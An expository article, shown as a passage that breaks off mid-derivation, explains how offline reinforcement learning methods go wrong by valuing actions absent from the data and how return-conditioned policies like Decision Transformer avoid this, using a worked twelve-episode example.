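# Returns-to-go versus Q and V functions in offline reinforcement learning: the problem of unseen actions

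## Offline reinforcement learning, returns and value functions

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that deals with making a series of decisions to collect as much reward as possible, where a reward is a number that scores one step. In its usual, online form, a program learns by trial and error, adjusting how it acts after observing what follows. In offline reinforcement learning, which older papers call batch reinforcement learning, the program has to find a good way of acting from a fixed set of recorded experience alone, produced by people or an earlier system.

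Interest in offline reinforcement learning is mostly practical. A hospital cannot assign treatments at random to find the best dose, and a central bank cannot try out interest-rate schedules to see which one works. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, gives both examples, along with a firm that inherits ten years of transaction logs and wants better prices without new experiments. Often the records already exist, as in a medical example from Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, where the data are real patients' treatment histories and the actions are the ones their physicians chose. They think offline learning might be the only workable way to apply reinforcement learning there, because nobody would let a partly trained program treat patients.

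### States, actions and the behaviour policy

A state describes the situation at one moment, for example a patient's symptoms and test results. An action is one of the choices available in that state. After each action, the environment (everything outside the decision-maker) produces a reward and a new state. In the standard mathematical model, the Markov decision process, the next state depends only on the current state and action.

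A trajectory, or episode, is the sequence of states, actions and rewards in one complete run. Its return is the sum of its rewards. A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of taking action $a$ in state $s$. The goal is to find a policy with the highest possible expected return.

The policy that produced the dataset is called the behaviour policy, written $\pi_\beta$. It may be unknown, and it may be a mixture of several policies. For example, the behaviour policy behind a hospital's records is a mixture of many doctors' habits.

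Prudencio, Maximo and Colombini (2022), in *A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning*, contrast the offline setting with on-policy and off-policy learning. On-policy methods collect fresh experience after every change to the policy. Off-policy methods reuse stored experience but also keep collecting more. In principle, any off-policy method can run on a fixed dataset, but such methods often fail without new data because their designers assumed that further interaction would correct mistakes.

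If a program learning online wrongly rates an action as excellent, it tries the action, collects a poor reward and lowers its rating. Offline, it cannot try the action, so the rating stays the same and the error goes untested until someone uses the finished policy. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, notes that the consequences of actions nobody took in a given state are unknown, and that there is no way to check predictions about them.

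A learner could avoid the whole issue by doing only what the behaviour policy did. But then it could do no better than the behaviour policy. Levine and colleagues therefore regard "what if" questions as the core of the subject, since a policy that improves on the recorded behaviour must at some point act differently from it. (They also note a limit that no algorithm can remove. If the dataset contains nothing from the high-reward parts of the problem, it may be impossible to find them.)

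### Twelve recorded episodes

A problem with two states is enough to illustrate all of this. The start state has two actions. "Stop" gives a reward of 5 and ends the episode, while "Go on" gives 0 and leads to the second state. There, action A gives 4, B gives 10 and C gives 0, and each ends the episode. Rewards and transitions are deterministic, but the policy may choose actions at random.

The dataset holds twelve episodes.

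| Number of episodes | Actions | Return |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | stop | 5 |
| 6 | go on, then A | 4 |
| 2 | go on, then B | 10 |
| 0 | go on, then C | no record |

The average return is (4 × 5 + 6 × 4 + 2 × 10) / 12 = 64 / 12 ≈ 5.33. Judging by the counts, the behaviour policy stops a third of the time and goes on two thirds of the time, and in the second state it takes A three quarters of the time and B a quarter of the time. The best policy goes on and takes B, for a return of 10, and both of its steps occur in the data.

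### Return-to-go, V and Q

The return-to-go at step $t$ of a recorded trajectory is the sum of the rewards from that step to the end:

$$\hat{R}_t = \sum_{t'=t}^{T} r_{t'}$$

Here $r_{t'}$ is the reward at step $t'$ and $T$ is the last step. *Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021) uses this notation and trains a neural network to predict actions from states and returns-to-go. In episodes where the agent goes on and then takes B, the return-to-go is 10 in both the first and second states, because going on gives no reward. In episodes where it goes on and then takes A, the return-to-go is 4 in both states.

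A return-to-go is the sum of the rewards recorded from one step of a trajectory to the end of its episode. Computing it requires no estimate or model, but the dataset must keep the steps of each episode linked, so a set of unlinked transitions (state, action, reward, next state) is not enough.

Value functions are expectations, and they always refer to some policy. The V function, or state-value function, gives the expected return from state $s$ when policy $\pi$ makes every choice from there on. The Q function, or action-value function, fixes the first action as well:

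$$V^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t'=t}^{T} r_{t'} \;\middle|\; s_t = s\right] \qquad Q^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t'=t}^{T} r_{t'} \;\middle|\; s_t = s,\ a_t = a\right]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ means the average over everything that could happen while $\pi$ chooses the actions. Che (2025) uses this form in *A Tutorial* for problems that end after a fixed number of steps. Many other texts multiply each later reward by a higher power of a discount factor $\gamma$ below 1, so that distant rewards count for less. With $\gamma$ = 0.9, the 10 from action B would be worth 9 in the start state. The twelve-episode example uses no discount.

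The two functions are linked. V is the average of Q over the policy's own choices:

$$V^\pi(s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\, Q^\pi(s,a)$$

So under the behaviour policy, the second state has a value of 0.75 × 4 + 0.25 × 10 = 5.5. Going on from the start gives a reward of 0 and leads to the second state, so its Q value is also 5.5. Stopping has a Q value of 5, so the start state's V value is ⅓ × 5 + ⅔ × 5.5 = 5.33, as before.

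The superscript $\pi$ matters because an action's value depends on the policy followed afterwards. "Go on" is worth 4 under a policy that always takes A afterwards, so stopping would be better. It is worth 5.5 under the behaviour policy and 10 under the best policy. The immediate reward is the same in all three cases, and only the later choices differ. Che measures the quality of a learned policy by its shortfall, which is the start state's value under the best policy minus its value under the learned policy. The behaviour policy's shortfall here is 10 − 5.33 = 4.67.

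### Averaging returns and bootstrapping

In a real problem, the learner has to estimate these values from records. The direct method, Monte Carlo estimation, estimates Q for an action in a state by averaging the returns-to-go from every occasion on which the behaviour policy took that action in that state. Eight episodes go on from the start. Six earn 4 and two earn 10, so the estimate is 44 / 8 = 5.5, the correct value for the behaviour policy.

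A reliable average of returns can take a lot of data, because each return adds up many rewards and, in long episodes with random events, varies a lot from one run to the next. An episode must also end before its returns can be computed.

The alternative starts from a relation that holds for any policy:

$$Q^\pi(s,a) = r(s,a) + \mathbb{E}_{s'}\left[V^\pi(s')\right]$$

The value of an action equals its immediate reward plus the expected value of the state it leads to. This is a Bellman equation, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman. A Bellman backup adds the reward to the current estimate for the next state and uses the sum as the new target for the earlier estimate. Murphy defines bootstrapping as this process of moving an estimate towards a target that contains another estimate. An update needs only one transition, so the rest of the episode can be missing.

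Applied to the behaviour policy, a backup for "go on" gives 0 + 5.5 once the second state's value is right, which agrees with the Monte Carlo answer. The difference shows up when the aim is to find a better policy. Q-learning, the best-known bootstrapping method, uses this update after a transition from $s$ to $s'$ with reward $r$:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \eta\left[\,r + \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\right]$$

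The term in brackets is the gap between the target and the current estimate, and the step size $\eta$ sets the fraction of that gap that the update closes. If the episode ends at $s'$, the target is the reward alone.

Because of the maximum, the target uses the value of the highest-valued action in the next state, whatever the behaviour policy did there. This lets Q-learning estimate the value of the best policy from data that a worse policy produced. The Monte Carlo figure of 5.5 for "go on" includes six episodes in which the behaviour policy chose A, and there is no reason to choose A when B is available. An online learner could fix this without a maximum by switching to B, running new episodes and averaging again (Murphy calls this Monte Carlo control), but a fixed dataset provides no new episodes.

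With a step size of 1, a record of B in the second state sets Q for B there to 10, and a record of A sets Q for A to 4. A record of "go on" then sets that action's value to 0 plus the largest of the values of A, B and C in the second state. If the "go on" record had come first, the value of "go on" would have stayed wrong until a later pass through the data. Value moves backwards along a trajectory one transition at a time. In Murphy's small grid world with a discount of 0.9, a reward of 1 at the goal gives the neighbouring state a value of 1 in the first episode, the state before it 0.9 in the second, and the one before that 0.81 in the third.

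### Copying the record

Behaviour cloning ignores the rewards and estimates no values. It uses supervised learning to predict the recorded action from the state. In the example, a perfect clone would stop a third of the time, take A and B in the recorded proportions, and earn 5.33 on average. Cloning is fine if an expert produced the data, and researchers commonly use it as the baseline that an offline method should beat.

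Cloning has a second weakness, which appears only in longer problems. Levine and colleagues restate a 2011 theorem by Ross and co-authors. It applies to a clone that learns from perfect action labels but still errs at some small rate $\epsilon$ on states like those in the data. Over an episode of $H$ steps, the best possible bound on its expected number of mistakes grows as $H^2\epsilon$. One mistake can take the clone to a state unlike any in the data, where the low error rate no longer applies, and it may keep making mistakes until the episode ends. If an expert could also label the states that the clone itself reaches, the bound would grow only as $H\epsilon$.

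Filtered behaviour cloning makes crude use of the rewards by ranking the recorded trajectories by return and cloning only the top ones. The resulting policy depends on the cutoff. If the learner keeps the best two of the twelve episodes, it goes on, takes B and earns 10. If it keeps the best six, which are four stops and two B's, it stops two thirds of the time and earns 6.67 on average. Chen and colleagues, who call the method percentile behaviour cloning, tried keeping the top 10, 25, 40 and 100 per cent of the recorded timesteps, ranked by episode return. They point out that choosing the best percentage requires running the resulting policies in the environment, which the offline setting forbids. They therefore treat the method as a way of understanding their own, not as a realistic competitor.

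Ranking by return is safe here because every payoff is fixed. Prudencio and colleagues stress that good behaviour is hard to tell from lucky behaviour when a problem involves chance.

### The action that nobody tried

A reader of the problem description knows that C gives a reward of 0, but the learner has only the twelve episodes, and none of them includes C.

Monte Carlo estimation produces no value for C because there are no returns to average. Behaviour cloning gives C a probability of zero because it never occurs in the data. Q-learning, however, has to use a value for C, which is one of the three numbers in the maximum that sets the value of "go on". In the simple case where a table stores one number per state and action, Q-learning is guaranteed to reach the right values only if the data covers every action in every state repeatedly, and this dataset has no data on C. C's value in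 the table therefore stays at whatever the programmer entered at the start. In a neural network, it is what Rawat calls "pure extrapolation" from other states and actions, and it may be badly wrong.

The twelve episodes are equally consistent with C giving a reward of 0, 7 or 500. C's absence from the data is also weak evidence. Perhaps the people behind the behaviour policy knew that C was useless, as doctors know not to prescribe certain drugs for certain conditions, or perhaps they never thought to try it. An online learner could find out by trying C in a single episode, giving up at most the 10 it would have received from B. The offline learner can't try C, so it must trust a guess, assume the worst, or restrict itself to actions in the data. Avoiding C loses nothing if its reward is 0 but loses 490 per episode if its reward is 500, and the twelve episodes would be the same in either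 case.

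## How Q-learning comes to rely on values of unseen actions

In large problems a neural network takes the place of Q-learning's table of values. For each recorded transition, training reduces the squared gap between the network's output and the target:

$$\left( r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q_{\theta'}(s',a') - Q_\theta(s,a) \right)^2$$

Here $\theta$ are the network's weights, and $\theta'$ is an older copy of them, called a target network, that is updated only occasionally. This keeps the target fixed between updates.

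The dataset supplies $s$, $a$ and $s'$, but the update chooses the next action $a'$ by maximizing the Q-value over every action available in $s'$, including actions that no episode takes there. The update can therefore use the network's output for an unseen action, even though no update ever compares that output with a reward.

The state is never the problem during training. As Levine and colleagues point out, training evaluates the Q function only in states from the dataset, so only the action can be unfamiliar. (The finished policy may well reach unfamiliar states once it is in use, as *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) notes.)

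When actions are continuous, such as the forces on a robot's joints, a program cannot list them all to find the one with the highest value. Actor-critic methods instead train a second network, the actor, to output actions to which the Q network, called the critic, assigns high values. If the critic overestimates the value of an action that is not in the dataset, training moves the actor towards that action.

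### A false value of 15

In the twelve-episode example, suppose the network outputs 15 for action C. Training on the records of A and B sets their values to 4 and 10. Training on the records of "go on" then sets its value to 0 + max(4, 10, 15) = 15.

| Action | Episodes containing it | True value if the best choices follow | Learned value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stop | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Go on | 8 | 10 | 15 |
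| A | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| B | 2 | 10 | 10 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 15 |

The greedy policy, which always takes the action with the highest learned value, goes on, takes C and earns 0. A clone of the behaviour policy would have earned 5.33. The training error does not reveal this problem, because the learned values exactly match their targets for all four recorded actions.

The network's value for C causes harm only if it is above 10. If it had been 7 or −20, the maximum would still have been 10 and the policy would have been optimal.

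The error also spreads to actions that the data covers well. "Go on" occurs in eight episodes, yet its learned value is 15, which is 5 too high. If stopping gave a reward of 12 instead of 5, the greedy policy would still go on, because 15 is greater than 12. Even if a rule forbade C at the last step, the policy would get 10, when it could have had 12 by stopping.

Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2019) proved in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* that tabular Q-learning on a fixed dataset converges to the optimal values of a different problem, built from the data. In that problem, every unseen action ends the episode and gives a reward equal to its initial value in the table. Starting every entry at 15 therefore produces exactly the values above.

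A neural network's first guess can get worse during training, because the same weights produce the values of all actions. Suppose that each rise of 1 in the value of "go on" also raises the output for C by 0.5. The first backup raises "go on" from 5.5 to 15, which lifts C to 19.75, and this becomes the next target for "go on". The two values climb together and settle at 24.5. If C rose by 1 or more instead of 0.5, both values would grow without limit. This is one way for value estimates to diverge, even though no reward in the data exceeds 10.

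### Where the wrong values come from

Fujimoto and colleagues named this kind of mistake extrapolation error and identified three causes. It occurs when the target for an update uses the estimated value of a next action that is rare in the dataset or missing from it.

The first is absent data, which is the problem with C. It can occur even when the data contains only optimal behaviour. In one example, a problem has two states and two actions, and the only reward, of 1, comes from taking action 1 in state 0. The dataset contains only the optimal choices, action 1 in state 0 and action 0 in state 1. An older method that averages over similar states has data for each action in only one state, so it gives each action the same value in both states. With a discount of 0.9, those values are about 5.26 for action 1 and 4.74 for action 0. The resulting policy takes action 1 in both states, although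 copying the data would have been optimal.

The second cause is model bias. Q-learning estimates what tends to follow an action from the recorded outcomes, and a finite sample can misrepresent the odds. Suppose that going on led to a worthless dead end one time in ten. Eight records would contain no dead end about 43 per cent of the time, and Q-learning would then value "go on" at 10 instead of the correct 9. This error comes from an unseen outcome of a recorded action, not from an unseen action. One record of each action in each state is enough to avoid model bias in a deterministic problem, but a random problem may need unlimited data.

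The third is training mismatch. Training samples transitions uniformly from the dataset, so common actions have the most influence on the fit. The example has six records of A and two of B, so a network that could not fit both would fit A better, even though the best policy depends on B. Giving the B records more weight would help, but this cannot be done for C, which has no records.

### Why the errors become overestimates

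Taking the maximum over actions produces overestimates even when the error in each estimate averages zero. Suppose three actions are all truly worth 0, and each estimate is independently off by +1 or −1 with equal probability. The largest estimate is −1 only if all three errors are negative, which happens one time in eight, so its average is 7/8 − 1/8 = 0.75. With ten actions the average is about 0.998. Q-learning uses this largest value in its target, so an overestimate in one state becomes part of the estimate for the state before.

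Kumar, Tucker and colleagues (2019), in *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction*, wrote this down as a bound. Let $\zeta_k(s,a)$ be the total error in a value after round $k$ of Q-learning, and let $\delta_k(s,a)$ be the error that round $k$ itself makes in fitting its target. Then

$$\zeta_k(s,a) \le \delta_k(s,a) + \gamma \max_{a'} \mathbb{E}_{s'}\left[\zeta_{k-1}(s',a')\right]$$

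Training keeps $\delta$ small for recorded actions by minimising it, but does not do so for unseen ones. Because of the maximum on the right, the bound on the error in this state includes the largest error in the next state. For "go on", the fitting error is 0 and the error on C is 15, so the bound allows an error of up to 15, though the actual error is 5.

An online agent can try an action whose value it has overestimated and correct the error, and trying the action may even be useful exploration. Fujimoto and colleagues note that an offline agent never gets this correction, because it cannot try the action.

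Methods for reducing overestimation existed long before offline learning became popular. They include the target network, which is a delayed copy of the value network, and double Q-learning, which uses one estimate to choose the best next action and another to value it, so that an error that makes an action look best does not also inflate its value. *Safe Deployment of Offline Reinforcement Learning via Input Convex Action Correction* (2025) concludes that these methods only slightly reduce overestimation offline. That makes sense, since a delayed copy of a wrong value is still wrong, and two networks trained on the same episodes both lack any record of C.

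More data of the same kind may not help either. Kumar and colleagues trained soft actor-critic on expert data from HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. The resulting policies earned negative returns while the critic's values were large and positive, and enlarging the dataset did not close this gap. The return tends to rise early in training and then fall sharply, which Levine and colleagues call an "unlearning" effect. This resembles overfitting, except that overfitting should fade as the dataset grows. More data from the same expert mostly adds examples of the same actions, while the critic's errors are on other actions.

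### Three datasets for a hopping robot

In 2019, Fujimoto and colleagues showed how badly this can go. They used Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot rewarded for hopping forward, and an actor-critic method called DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient). In each experiment, one DDPG agent produced the data and a second learned from it, acting in the simulator only when the researchers measured its performance.

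For the first dataset, called "final buffer", the first agent trained online for a million steps with a lot of noise, $\mathcal{N}(0, 0.5)$, added to its actions. The researchers kept every transition to give the second agent wide coverage. In the "concurrent" experiment, the noise was smaller, $\mathcal{N}(0, 0.1)$, and the two agents trained at the same time on the same growing set of transitions. The "imitation" dataset held a million transitions from a fully trained expert.

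In all three, the offline agent did much worse than the agent that produced the data. Its value estimates were unstable or diverged, while the online agent's were steady. To check the estimates, the researchers took 100 recorded state-action pairs, ran the current policy from each to the end of the episode, and compared the returns with the critic's values.

The concurrent result is the most informative. Both agents used the same algorithm and the same transitions, yet there was a large gap between them in all five trials. They differed only in that the first agent's actions determined the data. When the first agent's critic overrated an action, the agent tried it and the bad outcome entered the shared data, but no such record appeared when the second agent's critic overrated a different action. With the expert data, the offline agent quickly moved to non-expert actions, "under the guise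 of optimistic extrapolation", and failed to learn at all.

A small extra experiment supports this reading. DDPG learned well from just 5,000 steps of a random policy on two toy problems, swinging up a pendulum and reaching with a two-jointed arm. Random actions leave few gaps in such small problems. So, at least for DDPG, how much of the action space the data covers matters more than how good the behaviour is.

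Continuous actions are a hard case because no dataset can contain all of them, but the problem also occurs in Atari games, where the player has only a short list of buttons. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Fujimoto, Conti and colleagues, 2019) used a single partly trained player to generate 10 million transitions for each of nine games. Standard Q-learning methods trained on this data did poorly, and even the best generally performed worse than the noisy player that generated it.

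Ordinary Q-learning can still do well offline. Agarwal and co-authors trained on the complete history of an online learner, 50 million transitions from a long series of changing policies, and matched an online learner's performance. Levine and colleagues cite a robot-grasping system that learned good strategies from about 500,000 logged attempts, though further practice on the robot improved it considerably. These results are consistent with the failures, because a learner that tries many things over a long training run leaves a record with far fewer gaps than one fixed policy does.

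### Wrong values without bootstrapping

Extrapolation error can spoil a policy in two ways. It can enter the training targets, as when the estimated value of 15 for C is passed back to "go on". It can also affect the final choice directly, because a greedy policy takes C if C has the highest estimated value, even when the values of the recorded actions are accurate. If the learner had estimated "go on" perfectly by averaging returns, the network might still output 15 for C, and the policy would still earn 0.

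In *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021) extended the concurrent experiment to 57 Atari games. They paired an active agent, which played and learned, with a passive agent that learned from the same batches in the same order. Both used a double Q-learning method. The passive agent generally failed to match the active one. After 100 million steps, the two agents preferred different actions in more than 75 per cent of states on average. In about 12 games, the passive network strongly overestimated some values, and the overestimation grew with training.

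On four of the games, the researchers then replaced the passive agent's targets with those computed by the active agent's networks, so that both agents learned from the same targets. This eliminated the passive agent's overestimation, but it still played poorly in all but the easiest games, such as Pong. The researchers concluded that bootstrapping amplifies the failure but does not cause it, and that the main causes are the fixed data and a flexible network that generalises wrongly to actions that are rare in the data.

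In another version, the passive agent began as an exact copy of a trained player and learned only from games played by a frozen copy of the same player. Despite starting with a good policy, it rapidly got worse in all but the easiest games, because the frozen player's records contained little about the actions that player avoided.

Ostrovski and colleagues also varied the source of the randomness in the data. The passive agent closed some of the gap when the active agent took random actions more often, but there was no substantial change when the game itself sometimes ignored the chosen action and repeated the previous one. The second kind of randomness adds variety to the outcomes but few new actions in a given situation, so this is decent evidence that missing actions hurt the passive agent.

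### Errors that act as rewards

Many offline methods alternate between estimating the current policy's Q function and improving the policy against that estimate, rather than computing a maximum at every update. In *Offline RL Without Off-Policy Evaluation*, Brandfonbrener, Whitney and colleagues (2021) found a further problem with repeating these steps, which they call iterative error exploitation.

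Their argument begins with the Bellman equation. A learned Q function $\hat{Q}^\pi$ satisfies it only up to some error, which they write as $\varepsilon_\beta(s,a)$ because it depends on the data from the behaviour policy:

$$\hat{Q}^\pi(s,a) = r(s,a) + \varepsilon_\beta(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\left[\hat{Q}^\pi(s',a')\right]$$

The error sits next to the reward and has exactly the same effect as a reward. The learned function is therefore a correct Q function for a slightly different problem, whose rewards are $r + \varepsilon_\beta$. It splits into two parts:

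$$\hat{Q}^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) + \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^t \varepsilon_\beta(s_t,a_t)\right]$$

The second part is the total false reward that the policy would collect. In the twelve-episode example, the false reward is 15 for C and 0 for everything else. The behaviour policy never takes C, so its total is zero and the estimate of 5.5 for "go on" is correct. Once the policy switches to C, the total for "go on" rises to 15, and the next round of evaluation carries this total back to the start.

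With many states, the process is more gradual. Each improvement step moves the policy towards higher values, whether these come from real or false rewards, so each new policy can collect more of the false ones. This takes it further from the data, where errors tend to be larger, and eventually the false rewards can outweigh the real ones. The derivation simplifies by treating the errors as the same for every policy, but the argument holds as long as they are similar from round to round. That is likely when every round reuses the same data and starts from the previous round's network.

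In a small example grid world, one state always gives a reward of 1, and many others give random rewards that average −0.5 with a standard deviation of 1. The dataset has 100 trajectories of 100 steps. If it contains just one reward from a bad state, there is roughly a one in fifteen chance that the reward is above 1, which makes that state look better than the good one. In the run that Brandfonbrener and colleagues show, the policy was best after a single improvement step, and later steps made it worse by spreading such overestimates to other states.

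They also tested the idea on a HalfCheetah dataset from a moderately skilled policy. They trained an iterative actor-critic method and saved its policies at various points. To estimate the true values of 1,000 state-action pairs, they ran each saved policy three times from each pair. The critic used in training overestimated these values. They then trained new critics from scratch to evaluate the same policies, using separate data from the same behaviour policy, and the new critics did not show the same bias.

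If the overestimation came only from how hard these policies are to evaluate, the new critics should have overestimated too. Their squared error did tend to grow as the policies moved away from the behaviour policy, but the policies had not been optimised against those errors, so the critics did not tend to overestimate. The test covers one dataset, so it doesn't measure how large the effect is elsewhere, but it separates two problems usually grouped together as overestimation. Distribution shift, the difficulty of valuing actions that the data rarely contains, would remain even with fresh data at every round. Exploitation comes from optimising repeatedly against the same errors, and one remedy is to stop after a single improvement step.

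Unseen actions are the natural source of such mistakes because errors are largest where data is thin, but actions in the data can cause them too. In the grid world, the errors come entirely from noisy rewards, so an unusually high recorded reward for an action in the data is enough to start the process.

### Bias that builds up over long horizons

Bootstrapping has another problem, which would exist even if the dataset contained every action in every state. Each target includes an estimate that was itself learned from another estimate, and so on to the end of the episode, so small errors can add up. If every backup added a bias of 0.1, the total bias after 4,096 backups would be about 410.

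Park, Frans and colleagues (2025), in *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, tested this with a combination lock. The lock has $H$ states in a row and two actions. In each state one action moves forward and the other sends the agent back to the beginning, and every step costs 1 until the agent reaches the goal. The datasets covered the actions evenly, so neither action was ever unseen. The researchers compared ordinary deep Q-learning, whose target looks one step ahead, with a version that looks 64 steps ahead. The target of an $n$-step method is

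$$\sum_{i=0}^{n-1} \gamma^i r_{t+i} + \gamma^n \max_{a'} Q(s_{t+n}, a')$$

The $n$-step version adds up $n$ recorded rewards before it uses an estimate. For a lock with 4,096 states, the 64-step version needs 64 backups in a row instead of 4,096, and the bias in the arithmetic above would be about 6.

As the researchers lengthened the lock from 256 to 4,096 states, the one-step method's performance fell faster. The two methods had similar gaps between their outputs and their targets, but the one-step method's values were much further from the true ones, and within an episode the error grew with distance from the goal. Training loss was again low despite these errors, even though no unseen actions were involved. Larger networks, lower learning rates and slower target updates helped little or not at all, though the researchers grant that some untested setting might still work.

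They then tested whether the same thing limits offline learning at scale. They trained four standard methods on four difficult simulated robot tasks, using datasets of up to a billion transitions, about a thousand times the usual size. They removed test goals that might require actions or states outside the data. No method solved all the tasks, and all four failed completely on the hardest, which involves moving eight cubes. Enlarging one method's network to 591 million parameters did not solve that task either. Switching the same method to $n$-step targets, with no other change, substantially improved its results on many tasks.

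Bias in the values can't fully explain the failures, since one of the four failing methods, behaviour cloning, estimates no values. Park and colleagues argue that long tasks also make the policy itself harder to learn, because the right action depends on a distant goal in complicated ways. On the cube task, methods made no progress unless they split the policy into one part that picks a subgoal and another that reaches it. The combination lock is therefore the cleaner evidence about bootstrapping, and the robot tasks show that the issue matters in problems of realistic size.

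Longer returns have higher variance. If each reward varies independently by the same amount, the variance of a 64-step sum is 64 times that of a single reward. Longer returns also depend more on the behaviour policy's choices. In the twelve-episode example, a two-step target for "go on" doesn't use the value of C, but it gives 5.5, the same as the Monte Carlo estimate.

Park, Oberai and colleagues (2025), in *Transitive RL*, add that $n$-step returns shorten the chain only by a constant factor and require tuning $n$ for each task. For problems where the aim is to reach a given state, they propose estimating the value of a long path by combining the values of its two halves. In the best case, a path of 1,024 steps needs about 10 rounds of combination instead of 1,024.

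### What changes with a V function

Learning the behaviour policy's V function from the dataset uses the target $r + \gamma V(s')$. This target contains no action, and $s'$ is always a state in the dataset, so the target never depends on the estimated value of an unseen action. In the example, this gives 5.5 for the second state, regardless of what a Q network would output for C.

Learning a V function no longer avoids unseen actions when the aim is to improve on the behaviour policy. The value of the second state under the best policy is the largest of its action values, and computing that maximum over all the actions requires a value for the unseen action C. Some later methods estimate the maximum from recorded actions only. A V function also doesn't rank actions, so to choose between A, B and C the learner needs either a Q function or a model that predicts the reward and next state for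 each action. The model has to extrapolate for C, just as a Q network does. If it predicts a state unlike any in the data, the V function's output for that state may be wrong too.

Long horizons affect V functions as they do Q functions. The target $r + \gamma V(s')$ still contains an estimate, so bias can build up over thousands of steps even when every input comes from the dataset.

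## How a return-conditioned policy avoids valuing unseen actions

A Q function takes a state and an action and outputs an expected return, whereas a return-conditioned policy takes a state and a return and outputs an action. The user requests an amount of reward, and the policy imitates what the behaviour policy did when it went on to collect that amount.

In *Reinforcement Learning Upside Down*, Schmidhuber (2019) proposed giving a network the desired reward and a time limit as inputs, instead of training it to predict reward. Srivastava, Shyam and colleagues (2019) built a working version in *Training Agents using Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning*. Kumar, Peng and Levine (2019) developed a very similar method at the same time in *Reward-Conditioned Policies*.

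Both groups relied on the observation that every trajectory, even a poor one, demonstrates how to earn the return it earned. An episode that goes on and then takes A shows how to earn 4, even though it doesn't show how to earn 10. Labeling each trajectory with its return lets ordinary supervised learning use all of them.

These early methods mostly learned online. They alternated between training and collecting new episodes, and requested somewhat higher returns as they went. Offline versions keep only the training step, and the best known is the Decision Transformer of 2021.

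### Training and use, step by step

Training begins by computing the return-to-go at every step of every recorded trajectory. The twelve episodes give twenty labelled examples, twelve from the start state and eight from the second state.

| State | Return-to-go | Recorded action | Number of examples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 4 | go on | 6 |
| Start | 5 | stop | 4 |
| Start | 10 | go on | 2 |
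| Second | 4 | A | 6 |
| Second | 10 | B | 2 |

The network then learns to predict the third column from the first two. When the actions are a short list, training minimises

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{\text{trajectories}} \sum_t \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t, \hat{R}_t)$$

which rewards the network for giving high probability to the action that the behaviour policy actually took. The inputs and labels come straight from the records and never change during training, so there is no need for a target network.

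The network can fail to use the return, in which case it just clones the behaviour policy. To prevent this, Kumar, Peng and Levine multiplied a representation of the return into every layer, which worked better than appending the return to the state.

The Decision Transformer uses a transformer, the type of network behind language models. It predicts the next action from the last $K$ steps, each represented by a return-to-go, a state and an action. Chen and colleagues set $K$ to 20 for most of their simulated robots and 30 for most Atari games.

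The user gives the trained policy a target return and the starting state. After each action, the program subtracts the reward from the target and gives the policy the remainder and the next state. With a target of 10, the policy goes on, receives a reward of 0, and takes B because the target is still 10. With a target of 5 it stops, and with a target of 4 it goes on and takes A. The policy chooses actions to match the target, so a user who sets a target of 4 gets 4 even though 10 is available.

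Subtracting each reward from the target matters when rewards arrive before the end of an episode. If continuing gave a reward of 3, the best episodes would have a return-to-go of 13 in the start state and 10 in the second. Without the subtraction, the target in the second state would still be 13, which matches no record from that state. Subtracting a penalty of 100 raises a target of 200 to 300, which may be impossible to reach, so Srivastava and colleagues capped the target at an estimate of the highest achievable return. They saw this problem in only one common benchmark, a simulated spacecraft landing.

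The same method works outside games and robots. Sodhi, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Effectiveness of Offline RL for Dialogue Response Generation*, applied it to a language model that suggests replies in customer conversations. They sorted the returns into bins, trained the model with a token for each bin, and gave it the top bin's token when generating replies.

### What the method leaves out

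Most offline methods need safeguards, such as a penalty for departing from the recorded actions or a deliberate lowering of doubtful values. The Decision Transformer uses none. Chen and colleagues conjecture that it can do without them because it does not optimise a policy against a learned value function, which "can exacerbate and exploit any inaccuracies" in that function. They did not test this directly.

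The conjecture is about optimisation, but the method also drops bootstrapping and the evaluation of any policy other than the behaviour policy.

A return-conditioned policy is trained without bootstrapping, so its training targets contain no estimates. A wrong output for C therefore cannot change the label for "go on", and small errors cannot build up over thousands of backups.

Without optimisation against a learned value, nothing searches through the actions for the highest output. Training raises the probability of recorded actions only.

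The third omission is any estimate of what a policy other than the behaviour policy would earn. Q-learning's correct value of 10 for "go on" is the return of such a policy, whereas a return-to-go is what the behaviour policy earned in one episode.

Removing each omission separately shows which one matters for C. The table keeps the earlier assumption that a Q network outputs 15 for C.

| Method | Bootstraps | Maximises a learned value | Evaluates another policy | Average return |
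| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Q-learning | yes | yes | yes | 0 |
| Average the returns, then take the highest-valued action | no | yes | no | 0 |
| Behaviour cloning | no | no | no | 5.33 |
| Return-conditioned policy, target 10 | no | no | no | 10 |

The last two methods work because they drop the maximisation. This supports the conjecture and fits the Atari experiments of Ostrovski and colleagues, where correcting the training targets was not enough to make the passive agent play well.

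Behaviour cloning makes the same omissions, so they explain why return conditioning is safe but not why it performs better. The improvement comes from the extra input, the return-to-go. *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a 2026 textbook, accordingly places the Decision Transformer closer to conditional behaviour cloning than to methods based on the Bellman equation.

### The ideal policy, by Bayes' rule

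In *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* (2022), Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues showed that, with unlimited data and a network that could fit it perfectly, this training would produce a policy that gives each action its probability under the behaviour policy, given the state and the return that followed.

Let $g$ be the requested return and let $P_\beta$ stand for probabilities under the behaviour policy. The probability that the behaviour policy takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then earns $g$ can be split up in two ways:

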